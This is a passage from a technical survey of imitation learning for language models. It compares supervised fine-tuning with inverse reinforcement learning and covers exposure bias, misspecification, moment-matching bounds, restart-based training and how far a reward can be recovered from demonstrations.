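Most demonstrators could answer a prompt in more than one way. For a reward between 0 and 1, the general limit on the loss is then D, or 0.1 in the example, instead of 4D². Halving this limit takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. Foster and colleagues also give a finer bound, in which the term that shrinks more slowly with added demonstrations depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected reward. If a writer picks at random between two equally good phrasings, that variation adds nothing to this term. If every token earns its own reward and the random choices matter a lot, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

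A learner that queries the demonstrator during training can't avoid this growth in general. Foster and colleagues proved a similar limit for deterministic demonstrators. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts, in which every method falls short of the expert's total reward by at least a constant times T/n when each of the T steps earns reward. SFT's upper bound grows at the same rate. A wrong action in this task lowers total reward by at most 1, so mistakes are easy to recover from, but querying the expert in the learner's own states still doesn't improve the rate.

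Online methods can do better under further assumptions. In a two-step example from the paper, the expert's first move is very hard to predict, but a good second move can make up for a bad first one. An offline learner needs many demonstrations to imitate the first move, whereas DAgger can make a poor first move, query the expert about what to do next and learn the repair within a few episodes. DAgger has the advantage here because the repair is easier to learn than the original behaviour, not because of the sequence's length.

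For the purposes of these results, inverse RL on text is an offline method, because the prefix that results from adding any token is already known. Sampling from the model therefore provides no information about the demonstrator beyond what is in the demonstrations. If inverse RL beats SFT without outside knowledge, it must make better use of the same data.

### What happened when the strings got longer

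The formula is of little use for predicting a real model's error. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so log |Π| is about 78 billion and the bound is too large to be informative for any realistic set of demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity give smaller numbers, but the useful part of the theory is its prediction that error won't grow with length if everything else stays fixed.

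Foster and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling rewards so that the total didn't grow with episode length. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's loss barely changed for the robot and fell slightly for the game.

Their language task was to close a string of open brackets of three kinds in the right order. They trained a small transformer as the expert, then trained a new one with the same architecture to imitate its output. A valid string earned a reward of 1. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the imitator did worse as the strings got longer.

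They attribute this to the task becoming more complex, with longer strings needing a more complicated expert. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices grew with length, and that it grew much less in a driving task where performance fell only slightly. The explanation is reasonable, but weight norms are a loose proxy for how hard a network is to imitate. Training a second imitator on its own prefixes, with the expert supplying the labels, would have shown whether exposure bias also contributed.

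### When no model in the set matches the demonstrator

A small student model usually can't reproduce a large teacher exactly, and no language model exactly reproduces the people who wrote its demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines misspecification error as the error that remains because the learner's set of policies doesn't contain the expert's, and points out that a better algorithm or more computation can't reduce it. An algorithm can still add error by choosing a policy much further from the expert's than the best one available.

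Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured this with an approximation factor C, defined by

D² of the chosen model ≤ C × D² of the best model in the set + an error that vanishes as n grows

For next-token prediction with log loss, they found that C can grow at least in proportion to the length T. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and answers have 1,000 tokens, SFT may choose a model whose squared distance is on the order of 0.1, even with unlimited data. They also proved an upper bound linear in T, provided that no model's probability for a token is too small a fraction of the demonstrator's.

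A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose 1 in 1,000 demonstrations is a pasted log file, and we use SFT to choose between two models. Model A writes ordinary answers perfectly but gives each log-file token a tenth of the probability it should have. Model B handles log files perfectly but gets the first token of ordinary answers wrong nine times in ten, so it gives each whole answer a tenth of the probability it should have.

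Each factor of ten adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the loss. B incurs this once in almost every answer, so its average extra loss is about 2.3. A incurs it at every token of a log file. If log files have 100 tokens, A's average extra loss is 0.001 × 100 × 2.3 = 0.23, and SFT correctly picks A. If they have 2,000 tokens, A's average extra loss is 4.6, and SFT picks B, even though B is wrong most of the time. A's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is about 0.002, while B's is about 1.4.

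In this example, the loss grows with length because log loss gives a lot of weight to rare, long texts that the model predicts badly, not because one mistake leads to another. The size of the mismatch also depends on the measure. A is far from the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, which weights such texts heavily. Foster and colleagues showed that log loss keeps its length-independent guarantee when the best model is close to the demonstrator by this measure.

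### Per-token losses and the model's own samples

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better per-token loss could avoid the factor of T. They considered any method that chooses the model's behaviour one position at a time, using the demonstrator's behaviour up to that position and the choices already made for earlier positions. They proved that every such method has a factor at least proportional to T on some task.

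The result covers some online methods, including Forward, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step, using the states its earlier policies reach. Training on the learner's own states therefore does not by itself remove the factor.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It applies most directly when each position has its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In the task used in the proof, the best model's squared distance is 2⁻ᵀ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 tokens, so multiplying it by 100 does no practical harm. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat and leave open whether other online methods could avoid the factor.

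One offline method does avoid it. The ρ-estimator, which they take from the statistics literature, compares each candidate model with every rival on whole demonstrated answers. For each answer, it takes the ratio x of the candidate's probability to the rival's and converts it into a score

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1, with negative scores favouring the candidate. It then chooses the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. In the log-file example, each ordinary answer gives A a score of about −0.52 against B, and each log file gives it at most +1, however long the file is. Since 999 of every 1,000 answers are ordinary, A wins easily. The resulting factor C is a constant that doesn't depend on length.

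The drawback is that the method has to minimise over candidates while maximising over rivals, which is computationally impractical for large networks. For simple models that apply a softmax to fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every fixed power of T, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. A factor such as the square root of T may still be achievable. The result also doesn't cover learners with access to the demonstrator's token probabilities, as in distillation.

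Rohatgi and colleagues compare their estimator with inverse RL, which also solves a min-max problem to bring two distributions over sequences closer together. An adversarial judge that scores whole answers doesn't use a per-token loss, so their barrier doesn't directly apply. If the judge's score is a probability, it is also bounded, which should keep a rare log file from dominating the generator's training. Inverse RL might therefore beat SFT because its comparison of whole answers tolerates a few bad mismatches, even without practice at recovering from mistakes or a reward that describes the task.

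There is no proof that the guarantee holds in practice. It applies to an exact solution of a particular min-max problem, and alternating updates to a judge and a generator may not solve even their own min-max problem. If the judge learns only from the demonstrations, the hardness result also limits the worst-case guarantees of an efficient version of inverse RL.

### Recovery when text can only grow

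A language model can't return to an earlier state, because every token it writes stays in the prefix. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) argue that after a wrong token there may be no continuation that resembles the training data, so a loss that encourages the model to return to normal text may not help. They gave the model a backspace token that deletes the previous token.

SequenceMatch also changes the loss, minimising a chi-squared divergence between the demonstrations and a mixture of demonstrations and samples from the model. It is a form of inverse RL that needs no separate reward model, because the reward is implicit in the language model's logits. To show the model how backspace works, Cundy and Ermon inserted occasional wrong tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a backspace.

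An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model used the MAUVE score to measure how closely open-ended output resembled human text. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training scored 0.85, and adding a backspace that let the model delete tokens gave 0.84. SequenceMatch, which combined backspace with a new loss, scored 0.91. The uncertainties were 0.02 to 0.03, so backspace apparently didn't help until the loss changed too. SequenceMatch was slightly worse at predicting the next token of human text, which would count against it if the only aim were a low SFT loss.

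A second experiment, on addition and subtraction in various number bases, comes closer to testing the loss without backspace. When the demonstrations contained no inserted errors, the model had no examples of backspace to learn from, and SequenceMatch improved only a little on the baselines. With a few inserted errors, its advantage grew. Behavioural cloning also improved when Cundy and Ermon inserted many plausible wrong digits into its training data, but not when they inserted random tokens. This suggests that a cloned model can learn from fixed examples of correction if the errors resemble its own. The evidence is limited, since the test set had 200 questions and Cundy and Ermon trained only two models per setting.

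A model may not need to delete a mistake if it can correct it in later text. For example, it can write "17 × 6 = 112", then add "no, 102" and continue. Reasoning models often do this in the working they write before an answer. Whether this counts as recovery depends on the reward. A corrected mistake only adds a few tokens if the reward depends on the final answer alone, but it still makes the text less similar to polished demonstrations if a judge compares the whole text with them. The judge that Bou and colleagues trained is not given the reasoning, so the generator is free to make mistakes there and fix them.

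The evidence on how well reasoning models recover from errors is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that a large teacher model often couldn't rescue a long student solution, so even a strong model can't always undo earlier errors. But students improved when Wang and colleagues trained them on worked examples of backtracking. The researchers placed each correction at the step where the teacher's probability for the student's text fell most sharply, because a false premise may not produce a visible contradiction until several steps later. The improvement reflects what the students learned from the teacher's correct reasoning as well as whatever they learned about fixing errors.

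Language models therefore seem able to recover from their errors, but not reliably. Clean SFT demonstrations may contain few examples of such recovery, though pretraining may have included some, since ordinary text contains arguments and corrections.

### Direct measurements of exposure bias

Researchers have disagreed about exposure bias in language models since well before reasoning models existed. In 2019, He, Zhang, Zhou and Glass found that language models can recover from their own errors, which largely cancels exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) disagreed and proposed a measure based on imitation learning.

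They gave the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles and had it continue each one to a total length of up to 512 tokens. Another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on those articles, served as an approximation of the ideal model. They calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position and summed it over the text. They then compared the total on the model's own text with the total expected if its error per token were the same as on human text, and counted any excess as exposure bias.

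The accumulated error grew more than proportionally with length, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic, but the amount was modest. When the model always chose its most likely token, the total error was about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, an excess of 61%. The quadratic bound would allow a factor of several hundred at this length. If the excess kept rising in proportion to length, the factor would reach about 13 after 10,000 tokens, a realistic length for a reasoning model, but such an old and small model is a poor basis for that extrapolation.

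The excess also depended heavily on how the model chose its tokens:

| How the model chose tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five likeliest partial texts | 70% |
| Always the most likely token | 61% |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% |
| Sampling with extra randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so training alone can't explain the differences. GPT-2 tends to get stuck in loops when it always takes the most likely token, and this repetition probably accounts for some of what the measure records. Developers can reduce the repetition by sampling differently, without inverse RL or any other new training. Still, an excess of 39% under plain sampling suggests that this model did have exposure bias.

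*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced exposure bias while training the student only on fixed text, not on text it generated. Standard distillation trains the student to match the teacher's final predictions. DistillLens also converts the hidden states of intermediate layers into token probabilities and trains the student to match those. The student, a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters, had clearly lower exposure bias than one trained by standard distillation.

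The results for answer quality also make on-policy training look less essential. Across five sets of instructions, average word overlap with reference answers was 17.2 for standard distillation and 17.5 for the on-policy method GKD. MiniLLM, another on-policy method, scored 21.3, and DistillLens scored 21.1 without any samples from the student. Combining MiniLLM and DistillLens gave 21.9, so the student's own samples may still have added a little. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and the models tested are old.

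Wang and colleagues found that in longer reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and its teacher each made different predictions after text written by the student than after text written by the teacher, and the difference grew as the text got longer. This is weak evidence of exposure bias, because two correct solutions that take different routes would also produce it. The measure in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* avoids that problem. But like Arora and colleagues' measure, it depends on a reference model whose predictions stay reliable after flawed text, and Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether such predictions stay reliable in long reasoning.

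### Failures that begin during training

Some failures of next-token prediction look like exposure bias but occur before the model has made any mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan described one in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Their task uses a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that node.

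The only hard decision is which arm to enter. After that, each node has just one onward connection, so the model can find the next node by looking up the previous one in the prompt. During SFT, the demonstrated prefix always contains the correct previous node, and the model quickly learns this shortcut for every step except the first. Choosing the first node requires working out the whole path, but once the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer train it to do that. With five arms, it guesses the first node and is right about 20% of the time.

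The model fails at the first token, when its prefix is exactly the prompt it saw in training, so a measure of exposure bias that compares prefixes wouldn't find the cause. The result is also consistent with the guarantee for log loss, because that guarantee assumes that training finds the best model in the set, and here training gets stuck even though a better model exists. Foster and colleagues similarly expect that when errors grow with length in practice, the cause may lie in the architecture, the data or the optimisation rather than in next-token prediction itself.

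Inverse RL could plausibly help with this failure. The model already picks the correct arm in a fifth of its samples, and rewarding the whole path would make that first choice more likely. The improvement would depend on sampling from the model, but it would come from rewarding the first token based on the path it leads to, not from learning to recover from mistakes.

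## Moment matching: what can be guaranteed with and without the model's own samples

The guarantee for log loss covers only SFT. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds for families of imitation methods, grouped by whether the learner acts on its own during training and whether it can ask the demonstrator what to do. In adversarial inverse RL, the learner acts on its own but can't ask the demonstrator, and the method belongs to the family with the strongest guarantee.

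### Three expansions of the imitation gap

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over T steps, with a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. The imitation gap between the demonstrator π_E and the learner π is J(π_E) − J(π). The learner can't compute this gap without the true reward, but it can take a set of functions that contains the true reward and try to keep the gap small for all of them. For a chatbot, one function might count the apologies in an answer. If the model and the demonstrator apologise equally often on average, a reward that deducts a point per apology gives them the same expected score. Such averages are called moments, which is where moment matching gets its name.

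The most direct expansion compares reward moments:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f of [average of Σ f(s, a) on the demonstrations − average of Σ f(s, a) on the learner's own runs]

Estimating the second average requires the learner to act. Adversarial inverse RL addresses this problem or a closely related one, using the discriminator's score as f.

Another expansion uses action values on demonstrated states. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and letting the learner act from then on. The handover argument behind DAgger's bound also works in reverse, with the demonstrator taking the first t steps and the learner finishing. The single-action swaps add up to the whole gap:

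J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ over t, on demonstrated states, of [Q^π(s, demonstrator's action) − Q^π(s, learner's action)]

This approach needs neither the learner's own samples nor queries to the demonstrator. But Q^π depends on what the learner would do later, so the method has to guard against every function that could be Q^π, with values anywhere from −T to T. Behavioural cloning belongs to this family, as does ValueDICE, an adversarial method that uses only demonstrations.

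The last expansion keeps DAgger's order, in which the learner acts first and the demonstrator finishes:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ over t, on the learner's states, of [Q^E(s, demonstrator's action) − Q^E(s, learner's action)]

Here Q^E is defined with the demonstrator taking all later actions. The learner has to generate its own states and then obtain the demonstrator's actions in them.

### The bounds

Swamy and colleagues treat each expansion as a game. A discriminator picks the function on which learner and demonstrator differ most, and the learner picks a policy that makes this difference small. Let e be the remaining average difference per step, relative to the scale of the functions in the game.

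| What the learner matches | Own samples | Queries to demonstrator | Upper bound on the gap | Gap in the worst known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Yes | No | order eT | order eT |
| Off-policy action values | No | No | order eT² | order eT² |
| On-policy action values | Yes | Yes | order eHT | order eT |

H is their recoverability constant, which is closely related to μ. It bounds how far an action's value can be from the average value of the demonstrator's actions in the same state, and is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from any mistake.

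The extra factor of T in the off-policy bound comes from the range of the functions. A one-step reward is at most 1, but an action value can be as large as T, so the same relative tolerance allows an error T times larger. If a task pays a single reward of at most 1 at the end, action values never exceed 1 either, and the same proof gives an off-policy bound of order eT. For a mathematics problem graded on its final answer, these bounds therefore give no worst-case advantage to using the model's own samples.

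### A loop and a cliff

Swamy and colleagues use two small problems to show where the bounds come from. In both, if T = 100 and e = 0.001, an off-policy learner can get the first action wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier example of quadratic loss.

In LOOP, the learner aims to spend time in a good state. A wrong first action leads to a bad state that the demonstrator never visited, although one correct action would lead back. The off-policy learner has no data for the bad state and may stay there, which gives an expected loss of about 10. A learner that can ask the demonstrator learns the way back, which reduces the loss from the same first error to about 0.1.

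In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the learner to the bottom, where it loses 1 per step for the rest of the run. The demonstrator couldn't climb out either, so H is as large as T. A 10% chance of falling at the start again meets the off-policy tolerance and lowers expected reward by about 10. In those 10% of runs, the learner spends nearly every step at the bottom, so a discriminator that compares reward moments measures an average difference of about 0.1, which is 100 times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance on this measure, the learner can fall in only 0.1% of runs, which lowers expected reward by about 0.1.

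Training on its own samples doesn't reduce the reward a learner loses in the fall. Reward matching includes all of that loss, so it requires a much lower error rate, which the learner may be unable to reach. Swamy and colleagues also proved that when recovery takes on the order of T steps, a learner with a fixed rate of wrong actions can lose reward on the order of T², even if it trains in the states it reaches itself.

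Text can resemble either problem, because H depends on both the demonstrator and the functions used in the comparison. If the judge reads only the final answer, an arithmetic slip that the model can correct later is a LOOP. If the judge scores every sentence, an answer that accepts a false premise and keeps defending it is closer to CLIFF. The token that ends the answer is probably the closest match to CLIFF in ordinary text, since the model can't add anything after it.

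### Why the quadratic bound doesn't contradict the log-loss result

Foster and colleagues proved that SFT's loss needn't grow with length when the model can represent the demonstrator. The off-policy lower bound shows only that some policies that solve the game to within e lose on the order of eT², and SFT might not produce one of them.

In CLIFF, the bad policy gives the correct first action a probability of 0.9. Every demonstration contains that action, so the policy's log-probability is about 0.105 nats lower per demonstration than the demonstrator's, or 421 nats lower over 4,000 demonstrations. SFT selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, so it would reject this one if it could find a better one. The lower bound also holds the per-step error e fixed as the run length T grows, so the chance of falling grows as eT. But with a fixed set of demonstrations, training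 with log loss limits the chance of any mistake in the whole run, so in CLIFF the per-step error has to shrink as runs get longer.

Swamy (2026) reconciles the results differently in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2021 work. Swamy writes that the thesis mostly concerns misspecification, where no available policy reproduces the demonstrator and errors can compound even under log loss. But the 2021 theorems and the thesis's later chapters on inverse RL assume that the demonstrator is among the learner's possible policies, so misspecification can't explain the difference between those theorems and the log-loss result.

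The thesis also cites a 2024 proof by Li and Zhang that interaction does save data if one counts labelled actions instead of whole demonstrations, and that the saving grows with T. This is relevant to distillation, where a developer pays for the teacher's probabilities token by token. The saving doesn't apply to inverse RL, which collects no extra labels.

### What the bounds imply for the two explanations

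A learner can't match reward moments without its own samples, so the guarantee of order eT applies to own samples and a learned score together and isn't evidence for either alone. The other two families are more informative because each uses only one of the two. ValueDICE learns a discriminator but never samples from the learner, and its bound is quadratic. DAgger uses own samples but no learned reward, and its bound is linear when mistakes are easy to fix. In this theory, training in the learner's own states prevents errors from compounding, and the learned score substitutes for a demonstrator who isn't available to label those states.

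The guarantee doesn't require the learner to identify the true reward. In CLIFF, the true reward might penalise the jump, being at the bottom, or both. A learner that matches the demonstrator on all these reward functions does as well as the demonstrator whichever one is true.

AdRIL, an algorithm from the 2021 paper, takes this to an extreme. Under simplifying assumptions, its reward is 1 for each action the demonstrator took in a demonstrated state, slightly negative for what the learner did in earlier rounds, and 0 for everything else. Swamy notes that AdRIL doesn't recover a reward function, but it beat GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, in all the simulated control tasks that Swamy and colleagues tried. With enough demonstrations, plain behavioural cloning also reached the best performance on those tasks, but AdRIL needed far fewer on one of them, making a simulated robot run.

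The set of functions has to contain the true reward. If a judge can't distinguish working code from code that fails, fooling it doesn't guarantee that a model writes working code. In a toy experiment, Swamy and colleagues had a drone fly through a forest in which the demonstrator swerved left around some trees and right around others. DAgger learned to match the average action and flew straight into a tree, even though it had labels for its own states. A version that compared whether the drone swerved, regardless of direction, made it through. A language model trained by SFT avoids this failure because it doesn't average two words into a third, but the experiment shows that the choice of what to compare can matter even when training is fully on-policy.

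The thesis adds that inverse RL avoids compounding errors if some reference policy performs about as well as the demonstrator and the learner can stay close to it, making only errors from which the reference policy could recover. The reference policy need not be the demonstrator. This matters for language models because Liu and colleagues found that a large teacher often couldn't recover from errors in a small student's reasoning. On-policy distillation depends on the teacher's feedback on such text, whereas inverse RL could still succeed if some other policy, perhaps one that writes shorter and plainer solutions, can recover from the student's errors.

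Comparing the bounds at equal e favors reward matching, because a given e is harder to reach by matching rewards. In a tree where each action leads to a new state, as each token leads to a new prefix, choosing the right action at each level of a demonstrated path means considering every action T times. Matching reward moments can mean searching over every complete path. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 10 tokens, there are 500,000 choices to consider in the first case and about 10⁴⁷ paths in the second. The practical difference is much smaller for a model that has been through SFT, because it starts with most of its probability on sensible paths. Still, a learner with limited computation could easily end up with a larger e under reward matching, and lose more than a cloned policy does.

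### When the demonstrator has information the model lacks

On-policy training has another advantage when the demonstrator knows something that the learner has to work out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a row of five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The demonstrator knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it, while the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull.

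Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. In the demonstrations, a pull favours that lever over any given alternative by 0.9 to 0.025, or 36 to 1. A learner trained on this data treats its own first guess as the same kind of evidence. If it guesses wrong and gets negative feedback, the odds in favour of its guess fall only from 36 to about 15, so it pulls the same lever again and becomes still more certain. If the feedback is wrong only 1% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.4 and the learner tries another lever. A small change in feedback noise can therefore decide whether the learner ever finds the right lever.

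In one simulated setting, the off-policy learner was right only 20% of the time after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator in every setting where the feedback carried any information. Both learners used exact probability formulas, so the result concerns the best each kind of training could do, not what a network would learn. Swamy and colleagues also proved that on-policy methods, which all train on the learner's own samples, can recover in a broader class of such problems, with or without a demonstrator to query.

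The advantage depends on feedback that arrives during the episode. When a model writes a single answer, the prefix doesn't show whether an earlier guess was right, and sampling more answers can't reveal the missing fact. The example is closer to a model that reads user replies or error messages from its own code.

### Restarting from demonstrated states

Adversarial inverse RL usually samples complete runs from the start. Swamy develops cheaper versions that start in the middle of a demonstration. One of them repeats these steps:

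1. The discriminator picks a reward that separates the learner's full runs from the demonstrations.
2. The algorithm picks a random time step and places the learner in a state that the demonstrator reached at that step.
3. The learner takes a random action and follows its current policy to the end. The reward it collects gives an estimate of that action's value.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, using data from all the rounds so far.

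In the worst case, ordinary inverse RL needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with T. With restarts, the number per round grows with T³ and the square of the number of actions. For 2 actions and 50 steps, ignoring constants and the required accuracy, that is roughly 10¹⁵ interactions without restarts and 500,000 per round with them. The restart bound is much larger for text, because the square of a 50,000-token vocabulary is 2.5 billion. A language version would have to sample likely tokens from the model instead of trying tokens at random.

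The proof only requires the learner to find a policy that scores about as well as the demonstrator under each learned reward, not the best possible policy. This is convenient for language models, whose highest-scoring answers may exploit the judge's flaws.

This weakens the guarantee to order eT², the same as for behavioural cloning, because the learner practises finishing from demonstrated states but not from states that its own earlier mistakes lead to. By this account, the learner's own continuations are enough to make the learned reward useful, but a guarantee linear in T also requires starting from states the learner reached itself.

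Restarts can still help where cloning doesn't. In an example from the thesis, a learner moves along three rows and loses reward in the bottom one, while the demonstrator always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's second move goes down 10% of the time and straight otherwise, and all later moves go straight. Cloning teaches it to go straight on the first move too, which loses an average of 9.9 in reward over 100 steps. If the learner instead tries each first move and continues from there, it discovers that moving up first, which the demonstrator never did, loses no reward, because a slip then takes it only to the middle row.

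FILTER, another algorithm in the thesis, mixes the two kinds of starting point. Swamy tested it on simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations for each walking task, and on mazes that a four-legged robot crosses. FILTER beat both behavioural cloning and inverse RL without restarts in four of five environments. For the walking robots, using restarts half the time worked better than always using them, which suggests that the robots also needed practice from their own starting points. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, always restarting worked best.

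A later chapter compares several methods on mazes of the same kind, and FILTER earned no reward there. According to a footnote, its earlier success also relied on mixing the demonstrator's actions into the data for policy updates. The later chapter builds on that mixing to avoid physical restarts, because a robot can't be started partway through a movement such as a backflip. One of its methods learns a simulator and restarts inside it. On the walking tasks, this method outperformed the alternatives with 150,000 steps in the real environment, compared with a million for the others. Language models don't need this workaround, because a developer can load any text prefix into them.

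Demonstrated states can be poor places to restart when the learner isn't capable of what the demonstrator did. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gives the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can never get there. A small language model could similarly learn to finish proofs whose first half it would never write. The paper proves that it helps to also restart from states that the best policy the learner can achieve would visit. In its control experiments, the researchers took such states from other data, which they didn't use to learn the reward. Performance improved with the same reward-learning method, so the choice of starting states mattered.

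None of these restart experiments used a language model. They show that training partly on the learner's own samples can work in simulated control, where the transition rules, rewards and sources of error all differ from those in text.

### Eight-token samples from demonstrated prefixes

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for language models. The method cuts demonstrated answers at many points and has the model write several 8-token continuations from each cut. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation, with its prefix, into a feature vector φ. Besides minimizing the usual SFT loss, training brings the average features of the model's continuations closer to those of the demonstrated text.

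This is moment matching with a discriminator that doesn't need training. If the allowed functions are weighted sums of fixed features, the best discriminator simply weights each feature by the difference between the two averages. The reward for continuation j out of n is

r_j = 2 φ_j · φ_demo − (2/(n − 1)) × Σ φ_j · φ_k, summed over the other continuations k

Suppose the demonstrated text has features (1, 0), and three continuations have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The first gets a reward of 2. The other two get −1 each, because they resemble each other but not the demonstration. The second term of the formula keeps the model from writing the same thing every time.

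Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on coding questions. The model solved more programming problems when trained with their method than with SFT, and the method was competitive with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for passing an automatic check. Their method also matched the features of demonstrated text best at every length tested, and its lead grew with length, although training never used more than 8 of the model's own tokens at a time.

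A model that samples only eight tokens gets little practice recovering from accumulated mistakes, so long samples from the model don't seem necessary for a gain over SFT. Reward recovery is also unlikely to explain the gain, because the score depends on one reference answer and the model's other current samples, and the feature network stays fixed during training. The remaining explanations are the short samples from the model, the comparison of several tokens at once, and the negative rewards. The comparison with SFT doesn't separate their effects.

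The method also predicted held-out demonstrations better than SFT did, even though SFT trains for that. Exposure bias can't explain this part of the gain, because in this test the model makes every prediction from demonstrated text rather than its own output.

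## What it means to recover a reward from demonstrations, and how to test it

Jelassi and colleagues improved a model with a score built from one reference answer and a frozen feature network. A score can evidently help a model learn even if the score doesn't describe the task, so the model's improvement isn't enough to show that inverse RL recovered a reward.

### Three claims about a learned reward

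Researchers make three different claims about the scores that inverse RL produces:

1. The score helped in training. A model trained with it beat a model trained without it.
2. The score tracks quality. Among several answers to the same prompt, it tends to rank the better ones higher.
3. The score is reusable. A developer can freeze it, then train a new model with it or apply it to new kinds of prompts, and still get good results.

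A learned score counts as a recovered reward only if it tracks quality and can be reused. AdRIL essentially gave a score of 1 to whatever the demonstrator did. This score helped simulated robots learn, but it can't be used to grade behaviour in states the demonstrator never visited.

To test whether the score tracks quality, researchers need answers whose quality they know from another source, such as human preferences or an automatic checker. The test also has to separate quality from style. If all the good answers come from the demonstrators and all the bad ones from a weaker model, a score that only detects the demonstrators' phrasing will still rate every good answer above every bad one. To test whether the score is reusable, researchers have to freeze it after the original run and optimise something new against it. This test is harder to pass because optimisation tends to find answers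 that the score overrates.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell studied how to infer a reward from behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally. They called degeneracy a key issue, meaning that more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any data perfectly because it makes all behaviour optimal. They proposed picking, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from alternative behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, and that how much this matters depends on what one wants to do with the reward.

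One source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ into

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

One way to change a reward is to add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to it at each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state (with Φ(s′) multiplied by the discount factor, if there is one). Over a whole answer, the added terms cancel except for the first and the last. If Φ is zero once the answer is complete, the total changes only by −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the same answer remains best.

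Suppose a correct three-token answer gets a reward of 1 at its last token and nothing before. If Φ is 0 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, 0.9 after the second and 0 at the end, the shaped rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They still add up to 1, but the first token gets most of the credit. In text, each prefix can arise in only one way, so any other way of dividing each answer's total reward among its tokens is also a shaping. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which token deserves the credit. *From r to Q* (2024) makes the corresponding point about human preferences between whole answers.

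Maximum-entropy inverse RL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, excludes the zero reward by assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, meaning that the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(r/β). Answers with higher reward are more likely, but those with lower reward still occur. With zero reward, this demonstrator would write random tokens, so sensible demonstrations rule that reward out.

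Demonstrations don't rule out shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a soft-optimal policy is compatible with any choice of value function, each of which gives a different reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general states and actions, and finds that the reward can also take any value on outcomes that the optimal policy never produces. A language model gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking there are no such outcomes, but a finite set of demonstrations gives almost no information about most possible texts.

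According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing a demonstrator's optimal behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules can determine the reward up to a constant. Written demonstrations all come from one environment, in which each new token is added to the end of the prefix.

### For text, the reward is a log-probability

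Suppose that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the reward can be any function of the prompt x and the whole answer y. The demonstrator's probabilities are then

π_E(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log π_E(y | x) + β log Z(x)

Z depends only on the prompt, so the reward is β times the demonstrator's log-probability, plus a constant for each prompt. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the step-by-step version, in which every compatible reward is the scaled log-probability of the action plus a shaping term.

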